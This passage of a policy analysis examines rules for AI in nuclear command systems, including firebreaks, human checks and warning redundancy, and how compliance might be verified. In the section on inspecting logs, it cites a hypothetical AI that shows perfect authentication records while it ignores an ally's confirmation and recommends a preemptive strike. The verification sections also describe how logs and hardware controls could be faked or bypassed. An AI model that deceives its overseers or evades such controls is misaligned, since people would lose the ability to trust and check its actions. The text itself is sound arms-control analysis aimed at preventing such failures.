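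Russia's caution about AI in nuclear decisions is also a reason not to wait, because it could disappear as the technology improves. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's missile forces, said replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because AI was not yet fully understood even for routine tasks. Su and colleagues rightly quote this as a sign of caution, but that caution depends on the technology being immature.

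### Rules for each stage of a launch

Governments can reduce and eliminate warheads, but AI is already spread through intelligence, planning and cyber operations, as the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* points out. A rule therefore has to specify which use of AI it covers. The nine nuclear-armed states have different equipment, but experts cited by Su and colleagues find that all nine make an affirmative decision after high-level deliberation, use information from both people and computers, and prepare their operations in advance. Rules could apply to these stages in any country.

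The easiest rule would keep AI out of authenticating an order and releasing a weapon. Kimball proposes that AI used in early warning and launch systems stay physically disconnected from launch authority. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to bar government spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliatory launch "highly risky" and advises against it. Such a rule would stop a faulty program from starting a war by itself. Most states would lose little, because checking codes requires exact answers, but a state that wanted automatic retaliation would have to abandon that plan.

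The drafters would still have to decide two borderline cases. Software that chooses a route for the launch message through a damaged network does not authenticate anything, so the rule could allow it as long as it cannot alter or hold back the message. The second case, uncrewed weapons, is harder. NTI warns that current technology has trouble identifying objects reliably, navigating without GPS and resisting cyberattacks. A ban on software that picks or changes a nuclear weapon's target after release would address the worst danger and still allow ordinary guidance. Su and colleagues go further. They want states to ensure that uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles never carry nuclear weapons, which would end Russia's Poseidon project.

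For early warning, the rule would allow AI only alongside an independent channel that does not use AI. This is consistent with Saltini's preference for built-in redundancy and with an article in War on the Rocks that warns against integrating AI without "adequate risk assessment, safeguards, and redundancies". The second channel would need its own sensors, software and communications, and officers would have to see its data separately. This would catch errors like those of 1979 and 1980.

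A state would have to pay to maintain older systems and train people to read them, and resolving a disagreement between the channels would take time. But the rule would keep most of the extra time that FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts AI in warning would give leaders, which a complete ban would lose. The rule would be hardest on states with few sensors, such as India, which was reportedly negotiating in 2024 to buy long-range warning radars from Russia. A state without two channels could comply by keeping AI out of its warning system, or by never launching on warning.

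A ban on machine-generated launch recommendations would address decision support. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argues that none of the main international efforts deals with this stage adequately. Kimball would forbid the use of AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans or to revise them during a war. This would stop a leader from approving an attack mainly because a computer had ranked it first. It would also rule out Robert Peters's forecasts of enemy reactions, at least when they compare nuclear options, and the peacetime planning that Herbert Lin considers fairly safe. Kimball's rule is simple to state, but it does not distinguish between a list that planners can study for a year and one that appears during an attack.

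A rule on human checks would have to specify what people do as well as how many take part. The officers who turn the launch keys, for example, have no say in whether to launch. A useful minimum might be two people who assess the warning separately, either of whom could declare the attack unconfirmed. At least one would use data that no model has processed. This would make it less likely that one tired or trusting officer passed on an error, but either person could also hold up a genuine warning. In March 2025, Su and colleagues urged states to discuss "the precise level and degree of required human control", but did not propose a number. The ethics committee of the French armed forces ministry wants clear chains of responsibility whenever a military system contains AI, but establishing who has to answer for a mistake would be of limited use after a nuclear war.

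Training is the least controversial rule. Su and colleagues find that existing agreements on military AI already call for programs that teach operators how the technology works and the legal and ethical problems it raises. Training for nuclear crews would have to include exercises in which the software reports high confidence in a wrong answer. Shanahan considers exercises and war games "crucial, yet insufficient".

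A rule guaranteeing time for doubt would be much more contentious. The Irregular Warfare Center says the lesson of Stanislav Petrov's false alarm is to "protect the interval between alert and action". A precise rule would set a minimum, such as five minutes between the first briefing and an order to launch. Judging by Bruce Blair's figures, an American president could comply and still launch the silo missiles before they were hit if the attack came from land-based missiles, but not if it came from submarines near the coast. A ten-minute minimum would end launch on warning in both cases. Governments that want to keep that option would therefore be right to treat a rule about time as a rule about their nuclear posture.

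### Firebreaks

Kimball uses the word "firebreaks" for automatic barriers in command systems that block any step toward nuclear use or escalation unless a person has approved it. The term comes from forestry, where a firebreak is a cleared strip that a fire cannot easily cross. Suppose a warning model wrongly reports an attack. Its report appears on a screen, but the computer has no connection to the equipment that prepares launch messages, and that equipment rejects any instruction without human authorization. The error can therefore affect launch preparations only if a person acts on it.

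That exception is the main weakness, because even if a firebreak stops software from acting, the software's output can still persuade the person who makes the decision. Presumably for this reason, Kimball combines the firebreak with limits on using AI to choose targets.

A barrier can also fail by blocking a valid order. Armed forces already accept this risk with permissive action links, devices that keep a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. But each new barrier adds to the risk. Commanders would probably ask for a way to bypass the barrier, and any bypass could also let an unauthorized action through.

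The Arms Control Association is developing the idea with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes earlier recommendations for reducing the risks as "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to write a list of specific policy options, test them in tabletop exercises based on American nuclear operations, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work in those countries. Starting with the United States makes sense because much more is known about its procedures, but a barrier that suits the American system may not work where several officials prepare the order together.

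The Arms Control Association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, published two articles on the subject in November 2026. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The other article discusses how to mitigate the risks of using AI in nuclear weapons operations. In a September editorial, the Association had proposed that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on firebreaks. Such talks could be easier to start than negotiations over a definition of control, since engineers can discuss how to separate two networks without agreeing on what counts as "meaningful" control.

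### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

The most specific proposals shared between rival nuclear powers come from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. At an event held by Brookings (2025), a speaker recalled that the participants soon found they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms. They responded with Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which consists of two parallel glossaries, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese. They added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Parallel definitions let each side see what the other means, but a treaty would need a single text.

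In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, published recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times, Jiang wants explicit red lines barring AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for incidents involving AI. Neither government has endorsed the recommendations.

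The better model for drafting is Sisson's rule that only humans may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command networks or strategically important infrastructure. It names an act and who may perform it, so it does not depend on a theory of control. But a commander might still approve a broad cyber campaign and let the software choose targets, which could include a nuclear command network. To prevent this, the rule would have to require human approval for each such network. The hotline would help if the software broke the rule anyway, since the attacked government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack.

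Russia's objection would apply again to the shared definition Jiang wants if Russia ever joined. The US and China could avoid this by defining the term as a list of permitted and forbidden acts. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest something similar in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua, considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic. He wants the two countries to break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risk at each one and look for red lines that both can accept.

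But Sun also advises the two sides to deepen the principle they already share rather than rush into detailed military talks, since neither is ready to reveal much about its nuclear forces. A more ambitious American proposal, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), would move official talks about AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts, without whom Sun's list of steps would be difficult to write.

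### A tool that ranks strike options

The hardest case for these rules is software that advises the president's advisers. Suppose that during a crisis, a program reads the warning assessment, the list of available weapons and the target files, and gives the advisers three options. It scores each option from 0 to 100 on how well it would destroy the enemy's forces and on how well it would avoid escalation, then ranks the options by their combined scores.

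| Option | Destroys forces | Avoids escalation | Total if destruction counts for 60% | Total if destruction counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large strike on missile silos | 90 | 20 | 62 | 48 |
| One strike on a naval base | 50 | 60 | 54 | 56 |
| Wait | 0 | 95 | 38 | 57 |

Under the first weighting, the large strike ranks first and waiting ranks last. The second weighting reverses the order, although the facts are the same. A president is supposed to make the political judgment of how much destruction is worth how much risk, but here a programmer may have made it years earlier. A trained model might not contain any one weight that an adviser could ask to see.

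The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on would allow this tool because the president still decides. The allies' 2022 wording would probably allow it too, as long as people reviewed the list. A ban on AI in authentication and release would not affect it.

The rule on warning would affect which options the software lists. If the software assumes that a reported attack is real, every option it lists is a response to that attack. The advisers should therefore not open the list until people have confirmed the attack through an independent channel. Otherwise, the detailed plan makes a false alarm look more credible.

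The ban on machine-generated recommendations would cover the ranking, but if it forbade only "recommendations", a contractor could remove the numbers and leave the options in the same order. Even if it forbade ranking, the software could still steer the advisers by leaving an option out. The Arms Control Association warns about this kind of omission, in which "algorithm-generated menus" neglect creative solutions. The rule would have to forbid the software to rank options, remove them or combine scores during a crisis, and require that every list include the option not to launch.

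The software could still calculate flight times, available weapons and expected damage for options that planners had written. An adviser could sort these by expected deaths, because he would have chosen the criterion himself. The escalation score should be removed, since nobody could check it. The rules could also require two advisers to write down their preferred course before looking at the list, which would take a minute or two but would show whether the software had changed their minds.

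Supporters of the tool can fairly answer that menus written by people also omit options, and that software could suggest missing ones in peacetime. Kimball's rule would forbid this if the software selected nuclear targets. Lin's conditions would probably permit it, because people would have time to examine each suggestion. Lin's approach seems better on this point. Planners would have to adopt or reject every option before a crisis, and the software could not add any during one.

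## Whether compliance could be checked

If nuclear-armed states adopted rules like these, each would want to know whether the others were obeying them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have "no means of verification of human control" over each other's nuclear weapons. Some of the methods governments could try would provide useful evidence, but none could show that a person will decide on a launch in a real war.

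### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Governments have mostly verified nuclear arms control by counting large objects. Kimball proposes that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers, which are under 800 each for Russia and the United States and about 550 for China. He thinks they could verify this remotely through their own intelligence-gathering. Counting was not enough under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because the banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The paper finds no comparable measurement that would reveal a dangerous AI model before it does harm.

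In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". He explains that satellites can photograph a missile silo, but AI work takes place indoors. Inspectors who got inside would have to see the code actually running on a computer to know what the computer was doing, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose.

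Software can also change after the inspectors leave. Building enough missiles to exceed a limit would take a government months or years, and its rivals would probably notice. Engineers could install a prepared program to bypass the president in much less time, and remove it before the next visit. The violation might not exist in peacetime. Soviet officials considered switching Perimeter to an automatic mode only in a "threatening period", so an inspector who came at any other time would have found officers at their posts.

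NC3 is also among the systems a government would be least willing to let a rival inspect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. For NC3, it may be impossible to do both. An inspector who learned how a launch order travels would know which links to cut, and one who studied the warning software could work out what kind of attack it would miss.

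Even good inspections would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgments, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley, who is writing about limits on the computing power used to train AI, expects a vicious circle in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and other states then demand more access. The problem would probably be worse for NC3, where a leak could help an enemy win a war.

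*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2023 argument by Baker that verifying AI agreements might be manageable if it concentrated on hardware such as chips. This makes sense for training the largest models, which takes thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use a great deal of power. It would hardly help with the launch pledge, because a state could break that pledge without using AI chips. Soviet engineers automated most of a launch with fixed rules and the electronics of the early 1980s.

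### Doctrine, exchanges and demonstrations

The easiest method is for a government to publish its doctrine, as resolution 80/23 asks. This would show only what the government is willing to say in public, but outsiders could compare a detailed text with later budgets, manuals and testimony. The detail matters because it is hard to find evidence against a claim as general as "a human is in control". For example, a statement that two officers assess every warning, one of them from unprocessed radar data, could conflict with a contract for software to replace one of them. However, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that nuclear-weapon states have consistently been reluctant to disclose details of NC3.

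Officers could explain their procedures to each other in private. The regular reports that Kimball proposes would go to a standing group of government experts, who would discuss them with the nuclear-armed states. The European Leadership Network suggests a minimum standard that could guide the questions, under which decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment and be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level. The answers could clear up misunderstandings, such as over whether "human control" includes a general acting on pre-delegated authority. Answers that changed from year to year would be a warning sign, but these exchanges could not show that a state had described its procedures accurately.

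There is a precedent for closer contact. At the end of 1999, Russian officers joined American ones at an air base in Colorado to watch missile-warning information together, in case the year-2000 computer bug caused a false alarm. The United States could allow this because it chose what appeared on the screens. The shared information was enough to reassure Russia about a particular alarm, but it would not have let the Russian officers check how the American system worked.

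A government could go a step further by building a mock system, a simplified copy of its launch network, and feeding it a false attack warning. Visitors could see that no order goes out until someone acts, and could try to get around that barrier. This would prove that the design works as described under the conditions they tested, but not that the real network has the same design or would work the same way in a crisis. Mock systems may be most useful for developing inspection methods, since both sides could practice on equipment that contains no secrets.

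### Inspecting cables, keys and logs

Physical separation is probably the easiest part of a real system to inspect. If a rule required warning computers to have no connection to launch equipment, inspectors could trace the cables in a command post while covers hid the machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this kind of access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet, though their main example is data centers.

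Such an inspection could prove that there was no cable in that room on that day. It could not rule out a radio link, a connection somewhere else or an undeclared second command post. Technicians could also reconnect the cable within minutes. The inspectors would learn where the command post is and how to get into it, which a government would be especially unwilling to reveal about a bunker meant to survive an attack. Even if the systems were separate, an officer could read a machine's recommendation on one and type it into the other.

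Hardware that requires a human action has similar strengths and limits. Inspectors could examine a launch device and confirm that its circuit stays open until two people turn their keys. They could not confirm that every way of launching the missiles goes through that device, or tell from the keys who made the decision.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more advanced version, in which a second processor monitors an AI chip and can report on or restrict what the chip does. States might use this to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. Aarne and Petrie call the military use of such enforcement "still quite speculative". A chip's owner could stop the reporting at any moment, or replace the chip with an unrestricted one when a war began. Aarne and Petrie also do not settle how the device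 could prove one fact about a weapon without revealing others.

To catch tampering during manufacture, they suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in a thousand, but this would work less well for nuclear command than for AI training. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would catch at least one of them 63 percent of the time. That is useful against a secret project to train a large AI model, which needs many chips, but a launch system might need only a few. The chance of catching any tampering falls to about 1 percent with ten altered devices and 0.1 percent with one. Inspectors would have to test every device in the launch network, so the government would have to show them every device.

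Test logs could show that during exercises a person approved each step before the system continued. Engineers can also seal a log cryptographically so that any later change is detectable, but the seal would not prove that the log was complete or came from the real system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a worse, hypothetical case in which an AI system displays perfect records of authentication while it ignores an ally's confirmation and recommends a preemptive strike. Ordinary software could also produce a misleading log.

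A log that recorded only approvals would also miss automation bias. Suppose an officer approved 200 machine assessments in an exercise, each within two seconds. Every entry would show a human in the loop, although he could not have checked any of the assessments. To detect this, inspectors would need the response times and the cases in which the machine was wrong. But an enemy could learn from the same data how quickly the crew reacts and which false signals fool it, so logs detailed enough to reveal automation bias would be dangerous to share.

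### Spies and insiders

Governments can gather intelligence without another country's permission by watching for new antennas and bunkers, following missile tests and intercepting messages. The United States tracked the 1984 Perimeter test, but specialists still disagree about what the officers in the bunker would do. Intelligence can therefore reveal that a machine exists without revealing how much freedom its operators have. A government that found proof might also keep it secret to protect its source, and other countries would then have to take its word.

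Someone inside a country's nuclear command system could reveal whether humans control launch decisions, which satellites cannot show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes whistleblower programs among its methods for agreements on large-scale AI. The paper also notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification, was notoriously violated. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program, and Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect.

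Insiders from nuclear command posts would come forward less often, because few people know how the whole system works, their governments watch them closely, and they would risk prison or death. Automation would also leave fewer potential witnesses, since the system would need fewer officers. One insider's account could be mistaken or planted, so other governments would want supporting evidence. If no insider came forward, that would not prove compliance.

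Weak detection methods can be effective in combination. If, for illustration, four independent methods each had a 5 percent chance per year of exposing a secret automatic launch system, together they would have about a 19 percent chance per year, or 87 percent over ten years. That might deter a government that feared the consequences of exposure. But if the government switched the system on only for a ten-day crisis, and there was nothing to find beforehand, the chance of exposure during those ten days would be about half a percent.

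### De-targeting and no first use

States have made other nuclear promises that nobody could check. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. This is the closest technical comparison with the launch pledge because it also concerned a computer setting. Neither side could inspect the other's missiles for target coordinates, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. There is no public evidence that either government broke the promise at the time, but it is hard to see how such evidence would have come to light. The promise was mainly a sign of better relations. It let both countries keep their war plans, and it could do little to reassure anyone once relations worsened.

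A no-first-use pledge is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has used them first. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, and Western governments mostly disbelieved it. East German military records that became available after the Cold War suggest that Warsaw Pact planners continued to expect early nuclear use in a European war. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

China has promised no first use since its first nuclear test in 1964. Foreign analysts could not check its leaders' intentions, but for decades they saw a small force and believed that most of its warheads were stored apart from the missiles. Such a force is poorly suited to a surprise attack, which made the promise more believable. China has since built hundreds of new missile silos and improved its early warning. American officials have become more doubtful, although the promise has not changed.

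The Chinese case suggests an indirect way to judge the launch pledge. Other governments may be unable to inspect a state's launch software, but they can often see whether its forces are vulnerable enough to give it a strong reason to automate. This evidence cannot prove a violation, because it shows motive rather than conduct, but it can show where the pledge is most likely to fail. Most of it comes from forces that governments can observe by satellite and have counted under earlier treaties.

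### Whether an uncheckable pledge restrains anyone

One possible conclusion is that a pledge nobody can check would have no effect, because governments that want to automate their launch decisions would do so in secret and the others don't need a pledge. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes a related argument against arms control in general. It doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical, and it says Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, even good verification would achieve little.

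The other conclusion is that the pledge holds as long as leaders have their own reasons to keep it, above all their wish to make the decision themselves. Checking would then matter only if those reasons changed, and governments could do a lot without inspecting each other. The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) asks every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized use, for example through internal reviews, which need no treaty or verification.

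This more hopeful view is the better one for the final launch order, at least among states with secure forces. If Russia secretly built hundreds of extra missiles, the United States might be at a disadvantage unless it responded. If Russia secretly automated its launch decision, Americans would be in more danger, but automating their own decision would not make them safer. A state therefore loses little by keeping this promise while a rival cheats. Lin's argument about agreements mainly concerns AI that helps a country find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. A state that alone held back from using that kind of AI could lose its ability to retaliate.

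But the hopeful view depends on what leaders want. A leader who distrusts his own officers may prefer to automate launch decisions, and he would have no reason to reveal it, unlike one who automates to frighten his enemies.

A promise that can't be checked would probably restrain governments least if it covered the use of AI in warning and advice, where compliance would also be hardest to verify. Faster software could give a state a real advantage there, and its leader would still formally make the decision. Officers might not notice how much they had come to rely on the software.

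Incentives could also change faster than governments could develop ways to check compliance. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. It began this work long before governments agreed on the treaty. Rival states could likewise start testing verification methods on mock launch networks before they agree on any rules.
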